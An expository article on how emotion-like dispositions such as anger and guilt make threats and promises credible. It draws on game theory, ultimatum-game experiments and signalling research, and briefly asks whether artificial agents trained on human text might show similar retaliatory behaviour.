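# Emotion-like irrationality in artificial agents and its effects on deterrence and bargaining

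## Why an irrational reaction can strengthen a threat or a promise

Emotion-like irrationality is a disposition to act against one's own immediate interest in response to events such as an insult or a threat. Examples include a person who spends a working day chasing a five-dollar refund out of anger and a family that keeps up a ruinous feud. The term does not imply that the agent feels anything, so it can apply to machines as well as people. People who react this way may do better than people who don't, because others take care not to provoke them. Economists, military strategists and psychologists have written about such reactions since the late 1950s because of this paradox. A disposition is adaptive if it leaves an agent better off overall than an agent without it, even though single acts go against its interests. Whether artificial agents have such dispositions is a much newer question,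 and most of the concepts for answering it come from work on people.

### Threats that nobody believes

*Emotions*, a chapter of online teaching notes on behavioural economics, gives the example of a customer who warns a company that bad service will bring a complaint. Complaining takes time and effort, so after bad service the customer gets −1 from complaining and 1 from letting the matter drop. The company gets 1 from good service and 2 from bad service that draws no complaint. Game theorists solve such problems by backward induction, reasoning from the last decision back to the first. The customer decides last and lets the matter drop, because that has the higher payoff. The company can foresee this, so it provides bad service despite the warning.

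Now suppose the customer has a temper, and complaining about bad service brings a satisfaction worth 3. Complaining then yields 2 and letting it go still yields 1, so the customer will complain. The company can predict this too, so it provides good service. The hot-tempered customer gets the good service that the calm one could not, without having to complain.

A threat is credible if its target expects it to be carried out when ignored. Only the angry customer's threat is credible, though both customers are attempting deterrence, which is preventing an action by threatening to punish it. Compellence is using a threat to make another party do something or give something up, and the same chapter gives an example of it failing. A customer with a faulty product demanded a refund and threatened to go to the consumer regulator. The firm judged that complaining would be more trouble for the customer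 than the refund was worth, so it offered store credit instead, and the customer complained anyway. The customer's anger was real, but anger strengthens a threat only when other people know about it, and the firm hadn't taken it into account.

In lecture notes on *credible commitments*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev distinguishes deterrence from compellence by timing, initiative and monitoring. Someone who wants to deter can set a tripwire and wait. Slantchev also points out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, because the maker must then carry out the punishment, while a promise does so when it succeeds, because the maker must then deliver the reward.

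That asymmetry gives promises their own credibility problem. Once the other side has done its part, the maker of the promise would often gain by breaking it, and the other side can foresee this. The usual remedy for both threats and promises is a commitment device, which binds an agent in advance to an act it would later prefer to avoid. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) gives the examples of a general who burns the bridges behind the army, so that the enemy knows the army can't retreat, and a merchant who gets a loan by signing a contract under which the law will punish a failure to repay.

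### From nuclear blackmail to a theory of emotions

Nuclear weapons made the problem of unbelievable threats urgent, because carrying out a nuclear threat could destroy the country that made it. In 1959 the economist Daniel Ellsberg spoke about "blackmail" and "madness" at Henry Kissinger's Harvard seminar and then, according to History News Network, gave a public lecture series in Boston, "The Art of Coercion". The RAND Corporation, a research institute, reprinted the 10 March lecture as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). In Ellsberg's game, a victim can resist or comply, and a threatener can accept the outcome or punish it. Punishing normally harms the threatener too, so the threat is inherently implausible. Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome this: the threatener can commit himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what the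 rational course would be, or appear irrational. He added that a threatener might also, like Hitler, really be irrational.

Ellsberg took up this last method later that month in a lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness". McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, reports that he distinguished two kinds of useful madness. The first is unpredictability. When war would be terrible, a threat may work if the victim thinks any action by the blackmailer, including war, is at least 1% likely. For example, if the victim loses 5 by giving in and 1,000 in a war, a 1% chance of war is an expected loss of 10, so giving in is better. The second is perfect consistency in pursuing strange aims, such as those of a blackmailer who is indifferent to the harm war would do. Ellsberg told McManus that the theory was a warning about how adversaries of the United States might behave and never a recommendation.

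In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the strategist Thomas Schelling described many of the attributes of rationality as "strategic disabilities" in certain conflicts. He added in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that seeming cool-headed and in control of oneself does not always help in deterrence. The idea that being or seeming irrational can strengthen one's threats is known as the rationality of irrationality. Richard Nixon hoped to exploit it in Vietnam. Leaders who have tried to look mad have had mixed results.

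Schelling's examples included fanatics and mental patients, which left open whether the idea applied to ordinary people. Two economists argued in the 1980s that it did. Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) argues that anger can make a threat credible and that warmer emotions can do the same for a promise. Robert Frank developed the promise side in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). Blushing exposes and embarrasses a liar, but being known to blush is a great advantage where people need trust, because others will risk dealing with someone who can't easily cheat them. In Frank's model, tastes can develop because they bind people to acts that will look unattractive later.

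Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) covers both promises and threats. According to *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), the book argues that guilt holds people back from cheating when cold calculation favours it, and anger pushes them to punish cheating when cold calculation favours letting it go. Both emotions matter most for people who give heavy weight to present costs and benefits, who would otherwise cheat or forgive too readily. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recalls two of Frank's cases, a family that kills in revenge and so brings revenge on itself, and a person whom guilt prevents from stealing a friend's wallet. Like guilt, a sense of honour makes a promise more credible, because someone who would be ashamed to break their word is a safer partner than someone who keeps recalculating whether to keep it.

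Collins accepts most of this but doubts that emotions are as hard to fake as Frank needs them to be, and thinks that calculation alone is often enough to make people behave well, since they behave better when someone is likely to catch them. Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel go further in *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004). They read Frank as committed to "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's proposal that rational people can adopt a policy of keeping faith with others who share that policy, and stick to it even when breaking faith would benefit them. They regard the criticism of that proposal as devastating, and ask how much of Frank's theory holds up without the proposal.

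Whether the angry customer is irrational depends partly on what counts as the customer's interest. If the extra 3 points are included, complaining is the better choice, and the customer is acting rationally in a different game from the calm one. Without those points, nothing in the game explains the complaint. This part of the dispute can be settled by convention, defining an agent's interest as its material stakes, such as money, time and safety, and excluding the pleasure of revenge. By that measure, the angry customer does act against interest. The rest of the dispute is about what happens in people when they punish at a loss, and there is experimental evidence on that question.

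### What people do in the ultimatum game

Most of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, they each get the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. By backward induction, if both players care only about money, the responder will accept any positive amount, and the proposer, knowing this, will offer the smallest amount possible.

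People behave differently in ultimatum game experiments. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020) report that, across a large number of studies from different countries, most proposers offer 40% to 50% of the total, the even split is the most common offer, and responders reject offers below 20%. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%. The rejection rate is low because generous offers are common, and it rises steeply when offers are stingy. In *Negative incidental emotions augment fairness sensitivity* (2016), participants rejected 1% of fair offers, 25% of moderately unfair ones and 77% of extremely unfair ones.

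A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to take $8 away from the proposer. This is costly punishment, which means paying to reduce the payoff of someone who behaved unfairly. The cost affects how often people do it, since Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer rejections when the sum was larger. Responders seem to earn more because of this habit. When experimenters take away the responder's power to refuse, proposers offer less, which suggests that they make decent offers partly because they expect bad ones to be rejected. In an anonymous game played only once, the individual who rejects an offer gains nothing by it, because the benefit comes from what proposers expect of people in general.

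In a large experiment reported in *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite* (Pillutla and Murnighan, 1996), responders rejected offers most often when they had enough information to judge whether an offer was fair and could hold the proposer responsible for it. Anger explained the rejections better than the judgement that the offer was unfair did. A person may therefore think an offer unfair and still accept it, but is more likely to refuse if angry. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game* (2024) reports that people reject offers far less often when they believe a computer made them, which fits this explanation because they have nobody to be angry with.

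In Aina and colleagues' account, a greedy offer frustrates a responder who had hoped for better, and the frustration causes anger. Whether the responder then rejects the offer depends on how sensitive they are to anger. *Credible Threats* (2025) extends this kind of theory to spoken and written threats, which influence behaviour through beliefs and emotions even where the standard analysis predicts no effect. In the paper's experiment, anger made threats credible, increased costly punishment and deterred exploitation.

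Reed and DeScioli tested how a responder's anger affects proposers. Before making an offer, with one dollar at stake, proposers received a demand and a short video from an actress playing the responder. When she demanded 70%, they offered more if her face was angry than if it was neutral, because they would otherwise have doubted her threat to refuse less. Her expression made no difference when she demanded 50%, since people already expect a responder to insist on half.

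### The case for a cooler explanation

Attempts to increase rejections by inducing emotion have had modest results. In the 2016 experiment above, anger cues unrelated to the game raised rejections from 33% to 36%. Fear cues raised them to 35%, which was not reliably different. Any effect of the cues was small and not specific to anger.

A harder test uses the impunity game, a variant of the ultimatum game in which the responder can refuse but the proposer keeps the larger share regardless. Refusing punishes nobody and makes the split more unequal, so fairness can hardly be the motive. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) reports that 30–40% of responders still refused unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the standard game. They refused at about the same rate when the proposer would never learn of it. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues took this as a sign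 of emotional commitment, meaning that some people refuse an insulting offer regardless of what refusing achieves.

*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) reports a very different result. In the study, 156 students played 48 rounds, half of them standard and half with impunity. Proposers could offer only 50:50 or 80:20 and didn't know which game they were playing, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the standard game and 6.5% under impunity, yet they reported more anger under impunity, where they could do nothing about the offer. Electrodes on their frowning muscles showed a slight reaction to unfair offers, but frowning didn't predict rejection. Social outlook did predict it. In the standard game, people classed as prosocial by a separate questionnaire rejected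 46% of unfair offers, while more self-interested people rejected 27%. The researchers conclude that people reject unfair offers because they want to retaliate, and that anger accompanies this wish but doesn't drive the choice.

This is the best evidence against the emotional account, but it isn't conclusive. Average anger peaked between "a little" and "moderately", and participants reported it only after all the rounds were over. Forty-eight anonymous rounds probably don't make people very angry. The impunity comparison also counts only against anger that ignores consequences. Anger in Frank's sense is an urge to punish, so an angry person has little reason to refuse when refusing can't punish anyone. The frowning result is harder to dismiss, though it is correlational. In both experiments, refusals fell when refusing couldn't hurt the proposer, by about half in one and four fifths in the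 other. Much of human rejection seems aimed at the offender, but it remains unclear how much of it requires anger at the moment of choice.

### Four tests, and what fails them

The word "irrational" covers too many things to be of use alone. Adaptive emotion-like irrationality in the full sense has to pass four tests:

1. Cost: the act leaves the agent materially worse off than holding back would, even after counting anything the act itself can bring back later.
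2. Trigger: a provocation, such as an insult, a threat or a betrayal, sets the act off.
3. Cause: an internal state that the provocation produces drives the act, so that without the state the agent would not act this way.
4. Payoff: the disposition leaves its holder better off on the whole, which depends among other things on how well others can see it and how often they test it.

An agent that passes the cost and trigger tests behaves as if it were emotional. That alone doesn't show that anything like an emotion causes the behaviour, or that the behaviour benefits the agent. A retaliatory disposition, a tendency to punish a wrong even when the agent loses more by punishing than it can gain, may pass those two tests and fail the others.

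Random error fails the trigger test because it doesn't depend on how others treat the agent. A responder who pressed buttons by accident would reject fair offers as often as unfair ones, but people reject only 1% of fair offers and the majority of the most unfair ones. Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer is a partial exception because randomness can frighten a victim, but the victim has little reason to comply if the blackmailer may lash out anyway. Ordinary cognitive bias also fails the test, because it isn't a response to provocation. For example, someone may pay too much for a house because the first asking price stuck in their mind.

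A stable taste for fairness is much harder to tell apart from an emotional reaction, as the argument over the impunity game shows. Acting on it costs money, and an unfair offer triggers it. It fails only the cause test, because a person with such a taste would refuse the same offer a week later in a good mood. *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* (Rick and Loewenstein, 2008) distinguishes emotions that people expect to feel when the outcome arrives from emotions that they feel while choosing. Someone who declines a bad offer because they expect to regret accepting it is still weighing consequences, including the regret. To pass the cause test, a state must be active at the moment of choice.

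A proposer deciding what to offer may not care whether a refusal would come from principle or anger, since the proposer loses the same amount either way. The difference matters when circumstances change, because an apology or a night's sleep may end anger without changing a principle. Someone who wants to provoke a damaging reaction can also exploit a temper more easily than a principle.

A threatener who only pretends to be irrational will back down when the victim refuses to give way, because carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off. Until then, the pretence may work as well as real irrationality. McManus argues that opponents respond to the madness they perceive, so a leader who succeeds in seeming mad gets the same reaction as one who is. A displayed emotion is therefore weak evidence of the internal state behind it, whether in a person or any other agent.

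### Two expectations about machines

People commonly have two opposing intuitions about how artificial agents would do on these tests. One is that a machine is a cold calculator. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys a field whose stated goal has generally been to make agents as rational as possible, ideally by maximising expected utility with every action. Such a machine, if built to care only about its own payoff, would accept one cent in the ultimatum game and act like the calm customer in the first example. Nobody would believe its threats to act against its own interest unless it had some other commitment device.

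The other intuition is that a machine trained on human writing picks up human habits. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish systems that follow explicit rules of logic, which generally don't show the usual human biases, from systems that learn statistically from human data and pick up its biases. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, are in the second group. The text they learn from is full of grudges, insults, vows, and people who would rather get nothing than be cheated. A model that learned those patterns might turn down a low offer much as a person does, even though it has no use for the money.

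That last point makes the cost test hard to apply to machines, because the ten dollars a language model plays for are usually just words in its instructions. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that such models can appear irrational because people judge them by standards other than those used in training. They also describe behaviour that only looks irrational, such as the random moves a learning program makes to explore, or strategies that give up some profit to limit possible losses. These behaviours can serve an agent well, but they are not responses to provocation, so they would not deter anyone from cheating it.

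## When a disposition to retaliate at a loss pays

A disposition to retaliate can deter wrongs, but when deterrence fails, the agent suffers both the wrong and the loss from retaliating. Whether the disposition is adaptive therefore depends on how often deterrence fails. A small model gives the exact condition.

### A worked example

Suppose a challenger can take something from a victim, so that the challenger gains g and the victim loses L. The victim can then retaliate, losing a further c and doing the challenger harm h. Retaliating doesn't recover what the challenger took, so a calm victim never retaliates and loses L every time.

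A hot-tempered victim retaliates with probability r. A challenger who knows this expects to get g − rh by taking, where g is the gain from taking and h is the harm from retaliation. If rh is greater than g, the challenger expects a loss and leaves the victim alone, so the victim never has to fight.

Two things can go wrong. A challenger may fail to recognise the temper, assume that the victim is calm, and take. Let q be the observability of the temper, meaning the chance that a challenger does recognise it. Some challengers also take regardless of the consequences, and u is their share. The temper then works with probability q(1 − u). In every other encounter the victim loses L and spends a further rc, on average, on retaliation. The expected loss per encounter is

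(1 − q(1 − u)) × (L + rc)

The temper pays if this is smaller than L, the calm victim's loss. Rearranging gives

q(1 − u) > rc / (L + rc)

The left side is how often the disposition to retaliate works. The right side is the average loss from retaliating as a share of the victim's total loss when the disposition doesn't work.

With g = 4, h = 10, L = 4 and c = 6, certain retaliation (r = 1) is enough to deter, because 10 is more than 4. If every challenger cares about the consequences (u = 0), the right side is 6/10, so the disposition to retaliate pays only if more than 60% of challengers recognise it. The table gives the victim's expected loss at different levels of observability.

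| Observability (q) | Calm victim | Always retaliates (r = 1) | Retaliates half the time (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a temper would be better off calm if only half of challengers recognise the temper. If 40% of challengers cannot be deterred (u = 0.4), the temper works only 60% of the time even when everyone recognises it. That is exactly the break-even point, so no level of observability makes the agent better off than a calm one. The break-even point also depends heavily on the cost of retaliating, and would fall to 20% if c were 1 instead of 6.

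### An experiment with nearly the same game

The experiment in *Credible Threats*, with 294 participants, used almost this structure. A first mover could share a sum of money or grab an extra $10 at the second mover's expense. After a grab, the second mover could accept the remaining $1 to $5 or punish the first mover by leaving both players with nothing. In the model's terms, g and L were both 10, c ran from 1 to 5, and h ran from 19 down to 15. A first mover who cared only about money should therefore have shared if the chance of punishment was above 53% when punishing cost $1, or above 67% when it cost $5.

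In the basic version without messages, second movers punished 65% of grabs when it cost them $1, 38% when it cost $3 and 8% when it cost $5. First movers shared 68%, 35% and 8% of the time, respectively, close to the rates of punishment. But when punishing cost $2, 65% of first movers shared even though second movers punished only 48% of grabs, too few to make sharing more profitable on average. First movers may have feared losing everything or valued fairness.

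These players were strangers who couldn't tell who had a temper, so the deterrence came from what first movers expected of second movers in general. The model above leaves this out because it assumes that challengers treat anyone they don't recognise as calm. If challengers go by the average instead, then with g = 4 and h = 10 they will leave everybody alone once more than 40% of victims are sure to retaliate. Calm victims then get the same protection without ever retaliating at a loss. Whether retaliators can survive among such free riders is a question about evolution and learning.

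When second movers could send a message before the first mover chose, sharing rose from 41% to 58% across all versions of the game. More than half of the messages were threats. In the basic version, first movers shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. In that version, second movers who had made a threat punished 43% of grabs, compared with 18% for those who hadn't. The experimenters didn't assign the threats, so part of this difference in punishment may be because angrier people make more threats.

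Another reason, according to the paper's theory, is that a threat can change the person who makes it. The theory measures frustration as the gap between the payoff someone expected and the best they can still get. In the version where sharing gives the second mover $13 and a grab leaves $3, a second mover who expected $13 has a frustration of $10 after a grab and may punish, while one who expected the grab isn't frustrated and accepts the $3. Someone who makes a threat and believes it will work expects more, so being ignored makes them angrier. The theory also implies that r isn't a fixed trait, since people who get used to being robbed may stop retaliating.

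### Why a milder temper can do better

Retaliating half the time (the last column of the table) does better than always retaliating (the column before it) unless observability is perfect. It still deters, because 0.5 × 10 is more than 4, and it halves the expected loss from retaliating when deterrence fails. The required observability falls from 0.6 to 3/7, or about 0.43. The best r is the smallest that still deters, just above g/h = 0.4, which lowers the requirement to about 0.38.

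Schelling (1980) derived the same result, in different notation, in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* on random threats. He called a threat with r below 1 "fractional". With the numbers above, if threats fail between 40% and 62.5% of the time, certain retaliation loses more than it saves, but a fractional threat can still yield a net gain. A threat may fail because the threatener has misjudged what the other side wants or failed to communicate the threat, or because the other side has already committed itself or is unable to comply.

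The result assumes, as Schelling himself pointed out, that burglars either steal for money, in which case the same threat deters them all, or "steal for fun", in which case no available threat does. Real burglars vary more. Suppose half of the challengers value the prize at 4 and half at 7, and 60% of each group recognise the temper. Retaliating 41% of the time deters only the less eager half, and the victim loses about 4.5 per encounter, which is more than a calm victim would lose. Retaliating 71% of the time deters both halves and cuts the loss to about 3.3. A milder temper is therefore better only if it still deters most of the challengers who can be deterred.

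Someone who says "I may retaliate" also has a credibility problem, because they are admitting that they may not, and the other side will guess that they will prefer not to when the moment comes. Schelling's answer was that the final decision must be partly outside the threatener's control. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and won't slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver won't choose to crash, but at that speed a crash may happen anyway, so the hitchhiker has to take the threat seriously.

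A temper can make a threat to retaliate believable because its owner can't be certain whether the next insult will set it off, and can't simply decide that it won't. An agent that calculated everything would need some outside source of chance to make the same threat believable.

### Guilt and trust

Guilt can make a promise credible in a similar way. Suppose one person can entrust some business to another. If the business is not offered, both get 0. If it is offered and the trustee is honest, both gain 5. If the trustee cheats, the trustee gains 8 and the other person loses 5. A trustee who feels no guilt would cheat for the extra 3, so nobody who understands the situation offers the business, and the trustee gets 0. A trustee whose guilt would outweigh those 3 points will be honest, so anyone who can recognise this will offer the business, and the trustee gets 5. Frank's blusher benefits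 in the same way from being a poor liar.

Guilt does better than anger in material terms. A guilt-prone trustee whom others fail to recognise only misses out on business, whereas an unrecognised retaliator suffers the wrong and then loses more by taking revenge. If nobody trusts strangers, guilt is profitable as long as some people can recognise it. It is a disadvantage only where some people trust everyone, because a cheat can exploit them. The more such people there are, the more recognisable guilt must be to remain profitable. If 20% of people trust everyone, at least 15% of the rest must be able to recognise guilt. If 50% do, the figure is 60%, and above 62.5% the cheat does better even if all the rest can recognise guilt.

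Excess also matters more for promises. Schelling notes that an oversized threat costs nothing extra if it works, whereas an oversized promise does.

### Calm agents who act irrational

In a series of encounters, a calm agent can also retaliate so that later challengers think it has a temper. Economists have studied this through Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox. A monopolist with many branches faces potential rivals one after another. If a rival enters, the monopolist can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. The monopolist won't fight the last rival, because there is nobody left to scare off. The last rival will therefore enter whatever happened before, so fighting the second-last rival achieves nothing either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, so the monopolist never fights, even though fighting the early rivals to scare off the later ones seems sensible.

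*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that a small doubt about a monopolist's motives is enough to make fighting at a loss pay. In the model, a rival gets 0 by staying out, b by entering peacefully and b − 1 if the monopolist fights, where b is between 0 and 1. An ordinary monopolist loses 1 by fighting, but rivals think there is a small chance that they face a "strong" type that enjoys it. With b = 1/2, a rival will enter only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below a half. If the monopolist then fights, rivals must at least double their estimate that it is strong. The estimate can double only a few times before it reaches certainty, so only a few rivals will risk entering if the monopolist keeps fighting.

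In Kreps and Wilson's example, rivals initially put the chance that the monopolist is strong at 10%. Every rival stays out until only three are left, because until then even an ordinary monopolist is likely enough to fight that entering isn't worthwhile. The third-last rival enters. An ordinary monopolist then fights with probability 1/3, and if the monopolist fights, the estimated chance that it is strong rises to 25%. The next rival is then indifferent between entering and staying out. When more than ten rivals remain, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong is enough to keep the next one out.

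In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) get a similar result without assuming a monopolist that enjoys fighting. In their model, rivals only suspect that the firm may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. As this suspicion approaches zero, fights become vanishingly rare, but a fight still helps deter later rivals. A reputation is worth more to a firm that is patient and has many encounters ahead. They mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used to undercut new competitors in the early twentieth century, though it is hard to know whether the lines meant to frighten later ones.

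An ordinary monopolist that fights early rivals isn't retaliating at a loss, because it recovers the cost by deterring later ones. Someone who watched only the early rounds couldn't tell it from a monopolist that enjoys fighting, but in the last round the ordinary monopolist gives in. An agent's behavior in one-off encounters and final rounds is therefore much better evidence of a retaliatory disposition than its behavior while it still has a reputation to protect.

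Kreps and Wilson acknowledge a weakness in these models. The outcome depends on which kind of irrationality the modeler assumes the other players suspect, and game theory offers no way to choose it. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a clever choice could produce almost any result. The models explain how a small chance of irrationality could have large effects, but they can't establish which irrational types people actually worry about.

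### Two stubborn bargainers

Pretending is less rewarding when both sides can do it. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two people dividing a sum of money. Each may be an obstinate type who always demands the same share and accepts nothing less. A rational bargainer can pretend to be that type. The first to change their demand reveals that they were pretending, and in the model soon accepts the other's demand. So each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first.

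Suppose the obstinate types on both sides demand 60% of the money, each bargainer has a 10% chance of being one, and both discount the future at 10% a month. Each bargainer expects the other to give in at a steady rate of 20% a month, which is just enough to make waiting worthwhile for a rational bargainer. If neither has given in after about eleven and a half months, each is certain that the other is really obstinate. A rational bargainer can expect the equivalent of getting 40% of the money immediately. Two rational bargainers who pretend to be obstinate are therefore both worse off than if they had, at the start, agreed to an even split.

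The result changes if one side has a stronger reputation. If the second bargainer has only a 1% chance of being obstinate, the overall probability that this bargainer gives in at once, whether rational or obstinate, is 90%, and the first bargainer's expected share is 58%. Asking for less can also help. If reputations are equal but one bargainer demands 50% while the other still demands 60%, the one demanding more gives in immediately 37% of the time, and the other's expected share rises from 40% to about 44%. Abreu and Gul find that when bargainers can choose among many demands and real obstinacy becomes extremely rare, the delay disappears and the more patient side gets the larger share.

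### Where retaliation stops paying

The game of chicken is the simplest case of two hotheads meeting. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. As *Emotions* explains, a driver known to be crazy wins because the other will swerve. If both are crazy, they crash. Kreps and Wilson found a subtler version when they let the monopolist and a single recurring rival each suspect the other of being strong. Both may then fight for a long time, each hoping the other will give in first. In their continuous-time version, an ordinary player gains nothing on average once the fight has begun, because the expected loss from holding out offsets the expected gain from winning.

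In the worked example, the challenger never hit back after the victim retaliated. If the challenger always hits back once, doing 10 of harm, the victim's loss from retaliating rises from 6 to 16, and the temper has to deter the challenger more than 80% of the time, instead of 60%, to be worthwhile. A feud can continue beyond that one reply. Suppose each side answers every blow with probability r, and with each blow the striker loses 6 and the target loses 10. With r = 0.5, a theft leads to one act of revenge on average, and the two sides lose a combined 16. With r = 0.9, it leads to an average of nine acts and a combined loss of 144, although the stolen item was worth only 4. With r = 1, the feud continues until one side can no longer strike.

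Two retaliators who understand all this have a strong reason never to start a fight, but they may start one by mistake. Suppose a victim always retaliates and 90% of challengers recognise this disposition. The victim then saves 3 points per challenge compared with a calm victim, but wastes 6 points each time it mistakes a harmless act for a provocation and retaliates. If there are 50 harmless encounters for every real challenge, misreading 1% of them cancels the whole benefit. If the innocent party hits back once, fewer than four mistakes per thousand harmless encounters cancel it. Most encounters in ordinary life are harmless, so a disposition to retaliate is worth having only if the agent very rarely misreads them.

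Mistakes also weaken the threat. Schelling compares this to a guard dog that bites passers-by as well as trespassers. Someone deciding whether to trespass cares about how much trespassing raises the chance of a bite. If a victim retaliates half the time after a theft and a tenth of the time when there was no theft, stealing raises the risk by only 40 percentage points. With h = 10, theft adds an expected harm of 4, which no longer outweighs a prize worth 4.

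Schelling argued that when tension rises between armed states and their forces go on alert, a false alarm, a panic or a misunderstanding is more likely to start a war that neither government wants. This risk helps to deter aggression, but it endangers both sides. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling also examined how each side's fear of what the other fears might multiply a small initial chance of attack, even when both sides are rational and understand their predicament.

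All of these failures matter more when the stakes are very high. If L stays at 4 but an agent would lose 4,000 by retaliating, certain retaliation is worthwhile only if it deters at least 99.9% of the time. The difference between a minor loss of territory and a nuclear war might be that large. In theory, a threat to retaliate with only some probability is much better. If retaliation would also make the challenger lose 4,000, a 0.2% chance of it is enough to deter, and the threat needs to work only two-thirds of the time to be worthwhile.

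That calculation averages over many encounters, but a catastrophe may prevent any later ones. Schelling preferred threatening a one-in-twenty risk of all-out war to threatening certain war, because if the threat failed, the threatener would still have nineteen-to-one odds of avoiding war. But fourteen such failures would more likely than not lead to war, and getting through the first few wouldn't prove the policy safe.

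## How others find out that an agent will retaliate

The worked example treated observability as a fixed number. Real challengers have to judge whether an agent will retaliate before they act, using cues such as its face, tone of voice or reputation. Calm agents would also gain from looking dangerous, so a sign of temper helps an agent only if calm agents find it hard to copy.

### When anyone can scowl

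Suppose 20% of victims have a temper and scowl at everyone, and the other 80% are calm. With the numbers from the worked example, a challenger leaves a victim alone if the chance of retaliation is above 40%. If no calm victims scowl, every scowler will retaliate. If a quarter of the calm victims copy the scowl, half of all scowlers will still retaliate, which is enough to deter challengers. Once more than three-eighths of them copy it, the chance falls below 40% and scowling no longer deters challengers. Calm victims lose nothing by scowling, so they have no reason to stop before that point. The victims with a real temper then end up worst off, because they get robbed too and still retaliate at a loss.

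Calm victims would stop scowling if it carried a penalty larger than the 4 points they stand to lose. But Cronk stresses in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena* that not all honest signals are costly. Some are reliable because only those with the quality being signaled can produce them. Frank's blusher gives such a signal, since hardly anyone can blush, or stop blushing, at will.

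Anger may work in a similar way. *The Face Of Emotion* (Reed, 2014) explains that deliberate and spontaneous expressions reach the face by separate nerve pathways. Damage to one pathway can leave a patient unable to smile on command but still able to smile at something pleasant, and damage to the other does the reverse. Some facial muscles are also called "reliable" because fewer than 10–15% of people can move them without feeling the emotion or keep them still while feeling it. Reed gives Woody Allen as an exception, since he can make his eyebrows look worried whenever he likes and they are therefore not evidence that he is worried.

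If 15% of the calm victims above could scowl at will, and all of that 15% did, 62.5% of scowlers would still retaliate. The scowl would still deter challengers as long as at least about 9% of victims had a real temper. A signal can therefore deter challengers even if some victims can fake it, but it has to be harder to fake when real tempers are rarer.

### The problem of mimicry

Frank's argument is weaker over many generations. Natural selection should favour people who look hot-tempered but aren't, because they get the protection without the losses that come with taking revenge. In his 1987 model, Frank assumes that honest and dishonest people look different on average, and he leaves out the possibility of a mutant that looks honest but cheats.

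The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier raised a version of this objection with Reed. He said that most animal signals are involuntary, yet biologists still have to explain why animals don't evolve to send false ones. Similarly, people's inability to fake an expression today doesn't explain why they never evolved that ability.

One possible reply is that the same emotion produces both the face and the revenge, so a mutation that removed the anger would also remove the scowl. This would make the signal stable only if the link is tight, and a second, voluntary pathway to the face suggests that it's fairly loose. Mercier's own answer is that people discount anger that seems out of place or comes from someone they don't trust. If so, an angry face is convincing largely because of its owner's track record. David Rand, a psychologist in the same discussion, concluded that being able to fake an emotion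 should help someone in dealings with strangers but hurt them with friends.

### Can people spot a temper in advance?

Frank's theory works only if people can recognise a temper before anyone has provoked it. To test whether they can, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014), in *Predictably Angry*, photographed 131 students in the Dutch city of Tilburg before telling them that they would be responders in an ultimatum game. Proposers had €9 and could offer either €5 or €2. Everyone offered €5 accepted it, but 20 of the 69 responders offered €2 refused. The researchers then showed observers in Amsterdam photographs of responders in pairs, one who had refused €2 and one who had accepted it, and paid them for picking out the refuser.

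Observers who saw photos were right almost 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who saw short silent videos were right 51.7% of the time, which isn't reliably better than chance. Accuracy rose to roughly 60% for the angriest quarter of refusers. Refusers tended to have less symmetrical faces, and an observer who always chose the less symmetrical face would have been right 69% of the time.

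The result supports Frank's assumption that faces carry some information about temper, but they carry little. If observers recognised some refusers with certainty and guessed about the rest, 55% accuracy would mean they recognised only 10% of refusers. In the worked example, observers had to recognise 60%, or 20% if retaliation did the retaliator little harm.

The proposers' own choice shows the same shortfall. With a 29% chance of refusal, a proposer who cares only about money expects about €5 from the low offer and €4 from the high one. The high offer pays better only when the chance of refusal is above 43%. Suppose a proposer could see the responder and judge with 55% accuracy whether they would refuse. A responder who looked like a refuser would then have a 33% chance of being one, so the low offer would still pay better. That chance would be 38% at 60% accuracy and 48% at 69% accuracy,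 which is enough to change the offer. In fact, the proposers chose without seeing the responders, so the 62 of 131 who made the high offer can't have been influenced by a particular person's face.

Research on promises has run into the same difficulty. *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) reports that people predict better than chance who will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither does. However, their predictions weren't accurate enough to stop selfish players from earning more than those who cooperated on condition that others did.

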